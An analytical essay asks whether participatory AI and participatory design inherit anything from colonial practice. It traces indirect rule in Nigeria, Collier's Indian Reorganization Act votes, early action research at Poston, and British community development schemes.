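# Participatory Design, Its Colonial Inheritances and Participatory AI

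## What participation means and what a colonial inheritance would be

Participatory design means designing a technology together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Researchers and trade unions in Scandinavia developed it in the 1970s, when the unions wanted a say in how new technology changed their members' work. Since about 2018, computer scientists, public agencies and community groups have applied the idea to artificial intelligence, usually under the name participatory AI. Many of them hope to give people AI systems have harmed or ignored some control over those systems.

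Writers on participation apply the word both to a union's right to bargain over the computers its members work with and to the older British practice of ruling African colonies through local chiefs. Bargaining gave workers leverage over their employer, while rule through chiefs gave a foreign government control over the chiefs' subjects. It is not obvious that the two have anything in common beyond the word. The question matters in practice because the people AI developers now most want to include are often descendants of people whom colonial governments also "included".

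### Being asked and being able to refuse

Several related practices share the vocabulary of participatory design. Action research aims to change a situation through repeated rounds of study, action and review, with the people concerned taking part. In participatory action research (PAR), the people under study also help set the questions and use the results, usually to change who holds power. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, say that PAR differs from participatory design in producing research rather than a technology. They add that the closely related practice of "co-design" typically lacks the political aim of participatory design.

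Consultation is weaker than participation because it means asking people for their views while keeping the power to decide. Consent requires their agreement before anything happens. Under the principle of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), Indigenous peoples may agree to or refuse a project before it goes ahead, with full information and without pressure.

A police department that wants to add face recognition to its street cameras can consult residents, record every objection and then switch the software on anyway. If the law requires approval from a body outside the police, residents can take their objections to someone with the power to block the purchase. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, found something like this contrast between two American cities. In Detroit, a fully documented public process around Project Green Light, a police surveillance programme,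 changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who had organised for years against the city's face recognition, ended up "beyond exhausted". Oakland has an ordinance that gives residents a legal part in decisions to buy surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena consider Oakland only a partial escape because the ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which its own organisers immediately recognised as a loophole. The study draws on twenty-two public documents from three places and no interviews, which is good evidence of how officials recorded objections but weaker evidence of why they then ignored them.

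Other writers make the same distinction. *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023), from the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes soliciting people's insight from heeding their refusal, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) calls for "enforceable standing rather than optional engagement". However, influence and the power to refuse do not always go together. A community may shape every screen of a system but be unable to stop it, and a village may have a veto over a dam it had no part in planning.

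Participatory AI is AI development in which affected people can influence what is built, what data it uses, how it behaves or whether anyone uses it. Findings about it depend heavily on how strictly one defines influence. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers that described their own approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings of a system but left the main design decisions to others. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) used a stricter definition for its atlas of 131 projects. Each project needed a documented mechanism through which affected people or frontline staff could influence decisions, and user testing alone did not count. Only 6 of these projects are public consultations, and 39 are community-led. The two results are compatible because Mushkani excluded much of what Delgado and colleagues counted.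 Even in the stricter collection, participation reached the framing of the problem in 85 projects but the development of the model in only 9.

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for presenting work as participatory when the participants had little influence or did unacknowledged labour. Writers on AI usually make the colonial comparison when discussing this practice, to warn about the purposes it can serve.

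### The claim about the 1920s

The best-known version of the comparison is in *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), by seven researchers, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind. They observe that scholars most often trace participatory methods to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, but object that the notion of participation had "played a central role in the administration of the British empire" long before. Their example is indirect rule, in which a colonial power governs through local chiefs or councils whose authority it grants, limits and can withdraw. By enforcing its orders through chiefs, they argue, the empire "claimed their legitimacy under the veneer of participation". They call this co-optation, which means bringing possible opponents into a process to gain their support without giving them control of it.

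The passage is four sentences long, in a paper about something else, and can be read as making three claims. The first two are that colonial participation came before participatory design and that participation made coercion look like agreement. The paper also uses the words "roots" and "colonial inheritances", which suggest a third claim, that the later practice came from the earlier one, but the passage names nobody who brought anything from colonial Nigeria to a Norwegian factory.

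In *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, the standard statement of indirect rule, Frederick Lugard, a former governor of Nigeria, called the relation between British staff and African rulers "co-operation". Later critics call it "participation". Chiefs took part, while most of their subjects paid the tax and obeyed, so the people most affected had less of a voice than a consultation would have given them.

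On the order of events, at least, the dates bear Birhane and colleagues out.

| Date | Strand |
|---|---|
| 1922 | Lugard publishes *The Dual Mandate*, on indirect rule in Africa |
| 1933–1945 | John Collier, one of the claimed inventors of action research, runs the US Bureau of Indian Affairs |
| 1948 | The British Colonial Office adopts the term "community development" for programmes that organise local people to improve their own area |
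| 1957 | The International Labour Organization adopts the first treaty on Indigenous and tribal populations |
| 1969 | Sherry Arnstein, in the United States, publishes a "ladder" that ranks forms of citizen participation by the power they confer |
| 1970s | Scandinavian unions and researchers begin participatory design; PAR takes shape in Colombia and elsewhere |
| Mid-1970s | Mainstream foreign-aid agencies take up participation, which becomes general in the 1990s |
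| 2018 onwards | 124 of the 131 AI projects in Mushkani's atlas begin |

### Three meanings of inheritance

If a colonial practice came before a participatory one, that is only weak evidence that the later practice inherited anything from it. "Inheritance" can mean at least three things, and writers on participation often shift between them. The division below is provisional, and a single case may fit more than one heading. Each heading requires a different kind of evidence.

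Documented descent is the strictest sense of colonial inheritance. It requires people, texts or institutions that carried a practice from one setting to another, such as an official who changed jobs, a reused manual, a citation or a grant. *A new continuity with colonial administration* (Cooke, 2003) makes the boldest claim of this kind. It argues that Collier developed action research as a tool of indirect rule over Native Americans, and that the World Bank's participatory methods rest on action research. If Cooke is right, participatory methods in foreign aid descend from colonial government. Each strand of participation needs its own evidence of descent, so a claim about the Scandinavian unions would require a separate link.

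Showing that two practices share a structure takes less evidence than showing that one descends from the other. They share a structure when they are alike in who sets the question, who decides and who benefits, whatever their origins. Cornwall (2002), in *Participation in Development*, quotes the researcher Jesse Ribot, who calls village committees for managing natural resources a "modern reproduction of indirect rule" when outside bodies use them to legitimate their own projects. Cornwall also remarks that the template for such committees already existed in many former colonies. Her remark is a claim of descent and needs archival evidence, whereas a close description of the committees could be enough to support Ribot's comparison.

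Structural likenesses to colonial rule are easy to find, because powerful people everywhere ask for opinions and then do as they please. Birhane and colleagues open their history with an example that did not require a colony, a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates the verb "to participate" through every person and ends on "they profit". A specifically colonial likeness would have to include a feature of indirect rule that ordinary high-handedness lacks. The best candidate is that participants owed their standing to the government that wanted their co-operation. Lugard wrote that the native ruler "derives his power from the Suzerain". Where southeastern Nigeria had no central authority to work through, the British appointed "warrant chiefs", and *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa on Trust* (2026) connects their poor local legitimacy with the Aba Women's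 War of 1929. By contrast, Pandey and Saxena point out that trade unions gave participation its force in Scandinavia because they held power independently of the institutions they dealt with. A useful test of any present-day panel or advisory board is therefore whether its members would still have a seat, and an organisation behind them, if the convener lost patience.

Inheritance can also mean colonial conditions that never ended. Some peoples still live under the state that colonised them, or under its direct legal successor, and on land that it took. When such a state, or a company working under its laws, invites them to participate, the invitation can be colonial even if nobody borrowed a technique from the 1920s. Māori speakers in New Zealand who kept recordings of their language away from technology companies were responding to a present relationship. The evidence for this sense of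 inheritance is in treaties, statutes, land titles and current jurisdiction. This sense does not apply to every former colony. Nigeria, for example, became independent in 1960, and although its committees may descend from colonial ones, or resemble them, the British state no longer governs the people who sit on them.

Pandey and Saxena extend the idea. They argue that much writing on participatory AI assumes a state that answers to its citizens, and that this assumption does not fit people who know the state mainly through surveillance and conditions on welfare, such as Black residents of American cities and Dalit communities in India. This is a serious point about power, but calling all of these relations colonial would require a separate argument for each.

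### What an origin can and cannot settle

Even proof beyond doubt that a participatory method descends from colonial practice would not by itself show that using the method today is wrong. That inference would be an instance of the genetic fallacy, which treats facts about how a person arrived at an idea as though they were automatically facts about what justifies it. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, traces the fallacy to a distinction the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between how a person arrives at an idea and what justifies it. *The Archimedean Urge*, by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, gives the simplest reason for resisting the fallacy: everything we believe depends on accidents of birth and schooling, so an accidental origin cannot by itself show that a belief is false or unjustified.

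Participation is a practice, so it is not true or false, but the worry about judging something by its origins still applies. In *Two Uses of Genealogy*, Koopman (2009) doubts that the historical development of our practices can strictly determine whether they are justifiable now. Even if Collier invented action research to govern reservations, a tenants' association that uses it to document damp in its own building does nothing wrong on that account.

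A method's origins, good or bad, do not settle its worth today, and defenders of participatory design forget this about as often as its critics do. Its beginnings in union politics do not justify a workshop that a company runs today. The method crossed the Atlantic without the unions. According to Birhane and colleagues, large American firms were already using it in the 1970s and 1980s to improve office products and to save time and money, with little prospect of empowering those who took part.

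Ward thinks arguments from origins are still useful in inquiry, even though they may be fallacious, because a cause is sometimes also a reason. A clunking noise that makes me believe my car needs servicing is also a good ground for believing it. The connection has to be shown separately in each case. According to Queloz (2020), explanations from origins can bear on what we ought to do when we still face the demands that gave rise to a practice, but they fail when those circumstances have changed. This can be checked in the case of participation. Colonial governments wanted local legitimacy without giving up the final decision. If a ministry or an AI company wants the same thing, what happened under colonial rule is relevant to it. That history is much less relevant if the institution has really handed over the decision.

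We can then learn from history how an arrangement tends to fail. Cornwall describes committees created overnight at a donor's whim, and warns that their members may be the existing gatekeepers of their communities, so that dissent within "the community" is hidden. In Cornwall's view, whether such bodies are democratic depends on who enters them, whom those people represent and what happens inside. By the same reasoning, they are not inherently colonial. We also can't learn from these failures how often participation goes wrong, because critics go looking for cases in which it did.

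## Indirect rule and the beginnings of action research, 1922–1946

Lugard remembered the first British staff in inland tropical Africa as poorly paid and "painfully insufficient", though they were responsible for territories many times the size of England. They coped by governing through local rulers. Lugard had run such a system in Northern Nigeria, and Ezekwem notes in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa, by Frederick John Dealtry Lugard* that his book about it became a handbook for British administrators across the region. In the book, Lugard is unusually frank about what the British gained from the chiefs.

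### How a chief governed for the British

In each Nigerian province a senior British official, the Resident, advised the emir or paramount chief. The ruler had to follow this advice on general policy, but he passed the instructions down to his headmen "not as the orders of the Resident but as his own". The Governor likewise fixed the general tax rate, while the ruler's headmen assessed what people owed and collected it. In the emirates about half of the money stayed in a "native treasury" that paid the emir, his judges and his police, and the rest went to the colonial government. Lugard wrote that the tax therefore looked to the person paying it like "a tax imposed by his own native ruler". Birhane and colleagues' phrase "veneer of participation" could describe this arrangement.

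The chiefs had some power. An emir could appoint and dismiss his subordinates, assign land to his own people and enforce local law through his courts. Northern Nigeria had fifty native treasuries, and by 1919 their reserve funds held £486,654. But a chief could not raise an armed force or impose a tax of his own, and any new rule he made needed the Governor's approval. Only the Governor could take land for public or commercial purposes, or transfer it from one community to another. The Governor also confirmed each new chief and could depose any ruler for misrule "or other adequate cause". Lugard thought these powers "rightly belong to the controlling Power" and did not regard the limits on chiefs as temporary.

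He had considered elected councils and decided against them because he thought educated Africans could not speak for so many different peoples, and their authority would clash with that of the chiefs. He also saw chiefs as safer allies. A revolt against the British would bring them down too, so they would come to share Britain's interests. And because they were bound to hear of any discontent, the government "cannot be taken by surprise". A chief's role in government therefore included telling the British what his people were angry about.

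Lugard presented indirect rule as respect for custom, but officials had invented the warrant chiefs through whom they governed the Igbo of southeastern Nigeria. The encyclopaedia article *Dual Mandate, Africa* calls indirect rule there "a total failure". The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani argues in *Citizen and Subject* (1996) that even chiefs with old titles often held new powers. Colonial governments let one man make rules, judge cases and punish offenders in the name of custom, while the councils and kin who had once restrained him lost their power to do so. If that is right, many Africans had less say under indirect rule than before it. Lugard would have replied that the emirs he dealt with had been raiding villages for slaves until the British stopped them. That may be true of those emirs, but it does not justify indirect rule among the Igbo.

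### Collier's Act

Until the 1930s the United States had mostly tried to dissolve the institutions of its Indigenous peoples rather than govern through them. Under a policy called allotment, it divided reservation land among individuals and sold much of the "surplus" to white settlers. John Collier wanted to end this. Densho Encyclopedia's *John Collier* describes him as a social worker among immigrants in New York who persuaded the city to open its schools after hours for community activities. He spent the 1920s campaigning for Native American rights and in 1933 became Commissioner of Indian Affairs, head of the federal bureau that ran the reservations.

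Collier's bill proposed self-governing communities under federal supervision. According to Who Built America?'s *A Bill of Rights for the Indians*, they were to receive more responsibility "as Indians show capacity for self-rule". Lugard had likewise tied a people's control of its own affairs to its "degree of development", as judged by the British. Unlike Lugard, Collier took his proposal to the people it concerned. He and his aides held ten meetings with delegations from the reservations while Congress considered the bill. However, he had not planned to let them reject the law. According to Clemmer (1986), in *Hopis, Western Shoshones, and Southern Utes*, Congress added the provision that allowed this.

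The Indian Reorganization Act of June 1934 stopped allotment, set up a loan fund and let tribes adopt constitutions and business charters. Haas (1947), in *Ten Years of Tribal Government Under I. R. A.*, gives the government's own account of the councils that resulted. Set beside Lugard's rules, their powers look like this:

| | Chiefs in Northern Nigeria | Tribal councils under the 1934 Act |
|---|---|---|
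| Who chooses leaders | Local custom, subject to the Governor's approval | Usually tribal voters, under a constitution approved by the Secretary of the Interior |
| Who removes them | The Governor | Voters at the next election |
| Land | Chief assigns plots; Governor can take land | Tribe can veto disposal of its assets; charters bar sales and long leases |
| New laws | Need the Governor's approval | Law codes need the Secretary's approval |
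| End of supervision | None foreseen | Most charters let a tribe seek an end to some controls after a fixed period, often ten years |

Both systems required approval from above. But an emir could lose his post if the Governor disliked him, whereas a councilman had the support of voters. Two-thirds of a tribe's eligible voters could also overrule the Secretary if he refused to lift controls that the tribe's charter allowed it to end, and Lugard's system had no such provision.

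The councils may not have been able to use all of this power. Haas was chief counsel of the Indian Service and believed in the Act, so his complaints carry some weight. He reports that officials sometimes made economic plans for Indian property "with little or no participation by the Indians", and that some local staff stayed away from council meetings. He compares their attitude to that of "a colonial administrator who feels a keen sense of duty" towards people he considers inferior. Haas himself valued the councils' recommendations partly because voicing a complaint is "an emotional outlet", which officials could provide without doing what the councils asked.

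Outsiders judged the Act more harshly. The anthropologist Thomas Biolsi, quoted in *The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934* (Belloni, 2021), concluded that when it came to who controlled Indian affairs, the more things "changed", the more they stayed the same. Within three years, Senator Burton Wheeler, who had sponsored the Act, wanted it repealed. According to *Whose Deal?*, he thought it had enlarged the Bureau at the expense of Indian independence.

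Tribes still made gains. Haas counts about 160 co-operative livestock associations, up from a handful before the Act. The Makah of Washington State bought an abandoned construction camp from the government and moved 64 of its houses to their main village. In the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs' *The Goals of the Indian Reorganization Act*, the historian Frederick Hoxie argues that the Act's great achievement was to treat tribes as a continuing part of a modern nation. Some gains did not depend on the Act. The Shoshone and Arapaho of Wind River, in Wyoming, rejected it and still recovered more than a million acres, according to Clemmer.

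### Counting the people who stayed at home

Haas reports that the government held 258 elections between 1934 and 1936 on whether the Act should apply, in which 181 tribes accepted it and 77 rejected it. White (2024) explains in *Getting Out the Vote* that a tribe that voted no could not vote again without a special act of Congress, and a tribe that came under the Act could not leave it. The Bureau assured voters that refusal would cost them no existing rights, but also warned in one text that tribes outside the Act "will merely drift to the rear". On the Jicarilla Apache reservation, the superintendent held the vote on the day people came to collect their rations, to raise turnout.

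The Act applied to a tribe unless its members voted to reject it. In the first elections, rejection required a majority of all eligible voters, so not voting counted in favour. Haas says Congress wrote this rule. Clemmer instead blames Collier and the Interior Department's solicitor, Nathan Margold, for bypassing Congress by counting abstentions as "yes" votes. He finds that 17 tribes came under the Act even though most of those who voted had rejected it.

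The vote at Fort Totten, North Dakota, in November 1934 shows how this worked. Of the reservation's 521 eligible voters, 144 voted yes, 233 voted no and 144 did not vote. Opponents won 62 per cent of the votes cast but fell 28 short of the 261 needed for a majority of eligible voters. Counting the absentees as "yes" votes turned a defeat of 144 to 233 into a victory of 288 to 233.

Congress changed the rule in June 1935. A majority of those voting could now reject the Act if at least 30 per cent of those eligible voted. The amendment, now *25 U.S.C. § 5127* (2018), covers elections "heretofore or hereafter held". At Fort Totten 72 per cent had voted, so the "no" side would win under the new rule. Haas lists the reservation among those outside the Act, which suggests that officials applied the change retroactively there.

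Under the new rule, boycotting the vote could still hurt the Act's opponents. At Walker River in Nevada, 37 people voted yes and 41 voted no, out of 301 who were eligible. The Act applied despite the "no" majority because turnout was only 26 per cent. Thirteen more "no" votes would have kept it out. White reports that turnout at the Pueblo of Isleta in New Mexico looked too low because local custom barred women from voting. Collier's office adjusted the percentage so that the vote could stand.

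The Hopi of Arizona voted 519 to 299 for the Act in 1935, after a visit from Collier, but many conservatives refused to take part because they rejected the idea that a vote could bind them. Oliver La Farge, a writer whom Collier sent to help set up a tribal government, reported that no explanation could persuade them that their abstentions should not count as votes against the Act. One historian estimates that 1,566 Hopis were eligible to vote, which would mean that a third of them voted for the Act. Clemmer suspects that the electorate was larger and the share smaller. A Hopi council followed, but half a century later several villages still refused to send representatives.

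Officials also decided who counted as a tribe. Western Shoshone communities in Nevada drafted a joint constitution with their chief's approval. The Bureau rejected it because the communities were too scattered to be a single tribe, although the United States had signed a treaty with the "Western Shoshone Nation" in 1863. The Hopi villages had no common government but were given one. I think this resembles the warrant chiefs more than anything in the voting rules does, since in both cases the government chose the political unit and then dealt with its leaders as representatives. This did not happen everywhere. The Southern Ute in Colorado approved the Act by 85 to 10 with the support of their chief, Buckskin Charlie, and later elected his son as the first chairman of their council.

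In 1935 the Navajo rejected the Act by 7,992 votes to 7,608, and the result stood. No tax-paying subject of an emir had such a power to refuse. Haas attributes the defeat to false rumours that the government would confiscate the tribe's sheep and goats. The worry had some basis, though, because Collier's programme against soil erosion already involved controlling how many animals grazed on the range. In the Social Welfare History Project's *Indians At Work*, Collier calls the government the Navajos' "partner" in this programme, while remarking that they regarded their animals almost as children. In 1936 the Bureau divided Navajo and Hopi land into 20 grazing districts.

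### Did action research begin as a tool of indirect rule?

Soil conservation was also the area in which Collier's administration came closest to research. In September 1945, shortly after leaving office, Collier argued in *United States Indian Administration as a Laboratory of Ethnic Relations* that administrators and ordinary people should take part in research because they would have to carry out its recommendations. One of his cases was soil conservation at Acoma, a New Mexico pueblo that had voted 283 to 0 for the Act, though more than half of the electorate did not vote. Specialists were to bring their findings to the community, which was to work out and carry through the remedy. In Collier's account, the government backed this arrangement with a mandatory power that it held in reserve and used sparingly.

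The government's reserve power to impose the remedy is central to the management scholar Bill Cooke's argument. If Acoma could decline the remedy, its people had joined in research on their own problem, but if the government would eventually have imposed it, they were helping a policy already decided go smoothly. Almost every government keeps some such power, and a town that consults people about flood defences can usually build them over objections. Acoma's situation was colonial because its people had so little influence over the government above them. Haas notes that some states still barred Native Americans from voting in 1947, and New Mexico was one of them.

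Textbooks usually credit action research to the psychologist Kurt Lewin. The evidence is uneven for Cooke's larger claim that action research began as Collier's instrument of colonial rule.

In *A Foundation Correspondence on Action Research*, Cooke argues that Collier's early projects predate similar work by Lewin. There is direct evidence that Collier sponsored research for use in administration. The chronology of his papers published by ProQuest records a programme of research into Indian life that began in 1941, led by the anthropologist Laura Thompson, who had previously written a book about Fiji, then a British colony. Whether these projects were already action research depends on how much of the later method one reads into them. Collier's article appeared a year before Lewin's best-known paper, *Action Research and Minority Problems* (1946), but Lewin had written a memorandum on an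 "action research program" in 1944. The order of publication is therefore only circumstantial evidence about who invented the method.

The connection between Lewin and Collier is better established. They were friends and worked together, and soon after Lewin died in 1947, his close associate Ronald Lippitt exchanged letters with Collier about what action research should be. This is direct evidence of contact but only circumstantial evidence that Lewin got action research from Collier, since Lewin could have influenced Collier instead, or each could have influenced the other.

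Cooke also shows that Collier thought about his work in colonial terms. According to *A new continuity with colonial administration*, Collier called himself a colonial administrator and still advocated indirect rule in 1963, the year he published his autobiography. His own words are direct evidence of his opinions, but weaker evidence of what he was trying to do at Acoma twenty or thirty years earlier.

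The conclusion that action research was "a tool of indirect rule" is an inference from this evidence. It fits the reserve power at Acoma and the limited autonomy that the Act granted. But Collier had organised community activities in New York before he worked with any tribe and before Lugard published his book, so his belief in local participation may have come from that work. Action research also has another possible originator, the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno, who gave research participants a more active role and seems to have developed the idea independently. I think the evidence supports a narrower claim, that an admirer of indirect rule helped to develop action research while running what he considered a colonial administration. This is enough to trace one line of action research to colonial government, but not to show that colonial government was its only source.

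Some scholars of action research have welcomed Collier as a founder for reasons almost opposite to Cooke's. They regard him as more committed than Lewin to democratic collaboration, and suggest that Lewin gave him little credit because Lewin's version of action research put more weight on science. Collier's letters to Lippitt give this reading some support, because in them he argued against the idea of the action researcher as an expert in process with no values of his own.

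Lewin's purposes are hard to fit into a colonial story. He was a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany, and in the 1940s he planned research for the American Jewish Congress on how to reduce anti-Semitism and other prejudice. His 1946 paper condemned colonial exploitation. It also recommended Collier's policy towards American Indians as a better model for America's overseas dependencies, one that would lead gradually to independence. I think this can be evidence both of Collier's influence, as Cooke could argue, and of Lewin's opposition to empire, as his defenders could. Lewin saw Collier's policy as a way out of colonial rule, while Collier saw it as a more enlightened way to conduct that rule. In January 1946 Collier helped to draft a United Nations resolution on peoples without self-government, which became a basis for international supervision of the powers that ruled them.

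### Research in the camp at Poston

After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States removed more than 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and imprisoned them. In March 1942 the War Department asked Collier about using reservation land. He said he wanted nothing to do with another concentration camp, but agreed to a centre on the Colorado River reservation in Arizona if his office could run it as a model of community planning, with farm co-operatives, schools and a cultural life. The camp was called Poston.

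The government took land from the Colorado River tribes unilaterally, as Inouye (2024) recounts in *No Simple History*. It did so although the tribes had accepted Collier's Act, which Haas says gave tribes a veto over the disposal of their assets. They had voted for the Act by 119 to 8 and had a constitution that the Secretary had approved in 1937. Collier told the residents that the Japanese American prisoners held there would irrigate the land and develop the local economy. Officials expected the prisoners' labour to "reclaim" the desert for later Native use.

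Collier's office began planning research at Poston as soon as it took charge of the camp. Alexander Leighton, a psychiatrist on loan from the Navy who had studied Navajo and Alaska Native communities, directed the research. His unit, the Bureau of Sociological Research, trained young Japanese Americans from the camp as field workers. They took part by observing and recording camp life, but they did not control the research. According to an October 1942 job description, a junior analyst would study topics such as girls' clubs and family welfare under the general supervision of the camp's director.

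A strike broke out the following month. Densho Encyclopedia's *Poston strike* gives its immediate cause as the detention of two men accused of beating a third man widely believed to be an informer. Taking notes on one's neighbours for a bureau that answered to the administration must have been uncomfortable there. Camp officials negotiated an end to the strike instead of sending in soldiers. Leighton made the strike the centrepiece of *The Governing of Men* (1945), a book of advice on how to administer communities under stress.

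Earlier that November, Collier had visited and urged the inmates to organise themselves for a long stay. A few days later Dillon Myer, head of the War Relocation Authority, which ran the other camps, told them instead that their confinement was temporary and they would be resettled. Myer's agency took full control of Poston at the end of 1943 and dropped Collier's plan for a model community, but, as the Densho Encyclopedia points out, it copied his system of social analysts in its other camps.

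So only the part of Collier's scheme that kept administrators informed spread from Poston. Inmates may have benefited from it, since officials who understand a grievance are less likely to answer it with troops. Tamie Tsuchiyama, an inmate who worked for a separate university study, thought in August 1942 that people at Poston had more freedom than those in other camps. But the sculptor Isamu Noguchi, who had volunteered to live there and design its parks at Collier's request, soon became disillusioned and got himself released. The other inmates could not leave when they chose. The research helped officials run the camp with less trouble, much as Lugard's chiefs had helped the British by warning them of discontent. Several of the researchers later took their experience into development programmes abroad.

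## Community development from the Colonial Office to the War on Poverty, 1944–1969

In 1944, the Colonial Office's education advisers published *Mass Education in African Society*. They proposed a general education that would improve the life of a whole community, with the community taking an active part and, where possible, starting the projects itself.

*A British Approach to Colonial Development* (Maggetti, 2025) describes a 1948 conference at Cambridge, "The Encouragement of Initiative in African Society", which gave mass education a new name, "community development". Colonial officials, education advisers and academics attended. Lugard's system of indirect rule was going out of favour by then. Andrew Cohen, who chaired the conference and ran the Colonial Office's Africa Department, and Arthur Creech Jones, the colonial secretary, both wanted more Africans to take part in local government.

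Creech Jones was a former trade union official who had gone to prison as a conscientious objector in the First World War. He took so much interest in the colonies that people called him the "unofficial member of the Kikuyu at Westminster", after Kenya's largest ethnic group.

### Initiative, if possible

In November 1948 Creech Jones sent the governors of the African colonies a definition of community development. It was a movement "designed to promote better living for the whole community", with the community's active participation and, if possible, on its initiative. If the initiative did not come spontaneously, officials were to use "techniques for arousing and stimulating it" to secure an "active and enthusiastic response to the movement".

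This definition requires villagers to participate but makes their initiative optional. Officials would help a village that asked for a clinic, and would prompt a village that asked for nothing until it asked for something. The definition doesn't allow for a village that considers a project and decides against it, because an official who followed it would treat reluctance as a lack of stimulation. Its last phrase also describes villagers as responding to a movement that somebody else started. Creech Jones's list of what made for better living included soil conservation, improved livestock, sanitation, infant welfare and literacy. Few people object to clean water, but Collier's dealings with the Navajo had shown how bitterly people might object to soil conservation.

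Arousing people is not sinister in itself. Union organisers do it for a living, and Creech Jones had been a union official. But unlike a union organiser, a district officer still governed the people who did not respond.

In July 1949 a member of Parliament asked how many people had benefited. Hansard (1949), the record of parliamentary business, records that Creech Jones replied with almost the same definition but left out the clause about arousing and stimulating. He may simply have been keeping a written answer short. He said it was impossible to estimate the numbers but reported "evident success in many areas".

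### An argument for keeping the colonies

Maggetti finds that the British used community development to justify the empire to two audiences. In the colonies, it was supposed to make British rule look legitimate again and prepare people for self-government in a way that would preserve British influence afterwards. At the United Nations, it was supposed to fend off critics of colonialism.

The evidence for the first use comes from *Today*, a picture magazine that the Colonial Office produced for colonial readers between 1946 and 1957. It appeared in English, Hausa and Swahili, and by 1952 its print run had reached 100,000. Ten of its photo-stories covered community development in Nigeria, Kenya, Malaya and Fiji. In one of them, women in Eastern Nigeria paid for maternity homes by buying shares in a co-operative, and the editors praised the "growing sense of community action" among the Igbo.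 A generation earlier, women in that region had risen against the chiefs whom the British had appointed there. Maggetti points out that the magazine showed Africans as actors in their own improvement, while the British remained the gatekeepers of the process. Because the magazine was official, it is good evidence of what the Colonial Office wanted people to believe but poor evidence about the maternity homes, and Maggetti does not set out to judge the projects.

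At the United Nations in 1949, the British delegation rejected eight of ten proposed resolutions on colonial territories and abstained on the other two, but the General Assembly adopted all ten. The Colonial Office then decided to stop being defensive and use the UN's committees for "maximum publicity". It sent experts with long, detailed speeches about achievements in the colonies, and by 1952 Henry Hopkinson was telling delegates that community development was the "main characteristic of British colonial policy". Wilfried Chinn, the Colonial Office's adviser on social welfare, said that combating inertia required an effort "to get into the minds of people". He praised Uganda's all-African teams, which toured the provinces persuading villagers to raise their standard of living.

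The United States, France, Brazil and India all spoke well of the British programmes. India's opinion carries some weight because it had only recently become independent and had wanted a permanent mandate for the committee that questioned the colonial powers. Its delegates evidently thought community development was more than an excuse for empire.

### The camps in Kenya and the classes in Asante

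In Kenya the government was fighting Mau Mau, an armed revolt mainly among the Kikuyu, and held many suspected supporters in detention camps. It called their re-education "rehabilitation" and gave the job to the Minister for Community Development. In 1954 *Today* profiled the minister, Benaiah Apolo Ohanga, the first African in the Kenyan cabinet. *Today* wrote that community development in Kenya meant "more than organising clubs for handicrafts and sewing bees" and aimed at "reshaping the warped minds" of Kikuyu and others who, in its view, had been duped by Mau Mau.

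The detainees' community had already shown initiative by staging a revolt, and the government now used its techniques to replace that initiative with one it preferred. The United States had used the language of community to run Poston only a decade earlier. Maggetti's evidence establishes the name and stated purpose of the Kenyan government's policy, but not how far daily life in the camps resembled community development elsewhere.

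Kenya alone does not show how the whole policy worked. *It brought some kind of neatness to mankind* (Skinner, 2009) studies mass education in Asante, a region of the Gold Coast (now Ghana), using newspapers, local records and interviews with participants. Expatriate civil servants wrote most of the plan, but in 1951 newly elected African politicians voted for it unanimously. The following year the Ashanti Region alone had 754 literacy classes with 15,520 adult learners. The classes were in Twi and could open only where literate Asantes volunteered to teach them. The *Ashanti Pioneer*, a newspaper that attacked most of the government's policies, reported on this one enthusiastically.

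Learners also put the classes to uses the planners had not intended. Officials hoped that women would use their new skills at home and become models of domesticity, and that livelier villages would keep young people from leaving for the towns. Some of the women instead went to Kumasi, the regional capital, and earned money by making dresses or selling cakes and doughnuts. According to one of Skinner's informants, they spent some of it on school fees and on building houses in their home towns. Skinner calls mass education there "as much a negotiation between Asantes as it was a colonial project". The interviews took place about fifty years later. The interviewees mostly remembered the programme fondly, though some admitted that they had soon forgotten how to write.

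The Gold Coast plan was also part of dismantling indirect rule. The government was moving powers from councils of chiefs and elders to new local councils, two-thirds of whose members were elected. Literacy was meant to help the new councils work, but the campaigns never properly became part of the councils.

### How Americans carried the idea abroad

*Quests for Community* (Immerwahr, 2011) describes the American history. In the 1930s the US Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Agricultural Economics enrolled about three million farmers in discussion groups and set up 2,200 county committees to help plan farm programmes. Large farm interests objected, and the work ended in the early 1940s. At the War Relocation Authority, a team of 22 social scientists studied the internment camps until it disbanded in 1946. When President Truman began an aid programme for poor countries in 1949, his officials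 needed people who understood villages, and these two agencies had trained them.

| Person | Work in the United States | Later work on other countries |
|---|---|---|
| John Provinse | Bureau of Agricultural Economics; head of community management for the internment camps | Community development expert in Asia and the Middle East |
| Edward Spicer | Researcher at Poston and then for the camps as a whole | Wrote a leading manual on community development overseas |
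| Conrad Arensberg | Researcher at Poston | Wrote a manual for training aid workers |
| Morris Opler | Bureau of Agricultural Economics; analyst at the Manzanar camp | Studied Indian villages from Cornell University's field station |
| Carl Taylor | Head of rural research at the Bureau of Agricultural Economics | Adviser to India's programme |
| Douglas Ensminger | Head of research on community organisation at the Bureau of Agricultural Economics | Ford Foundation's representative in India, 1951–1970 |

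Collier's office ran the Poston camp, so one documented line of descent, in the strict sense, runs from his administration of Native Americans through the camp to foreign aid. But more of the experts came from the farm bureau than from the camps, and the bureau's committees of American farmers were in no way colonial.

The camp researchers took their way of explaining trouble into their later work. In a well-known report on unrest in the camps, John Embree mentioned the forced removal and the barbed wire but focused on the breakdown of social ties. Spicer came to see the camps as "ideal cities". Researchers who saw a lack of community as the problem in a prison camp were likely to see a village of landlords and labourers the same way.

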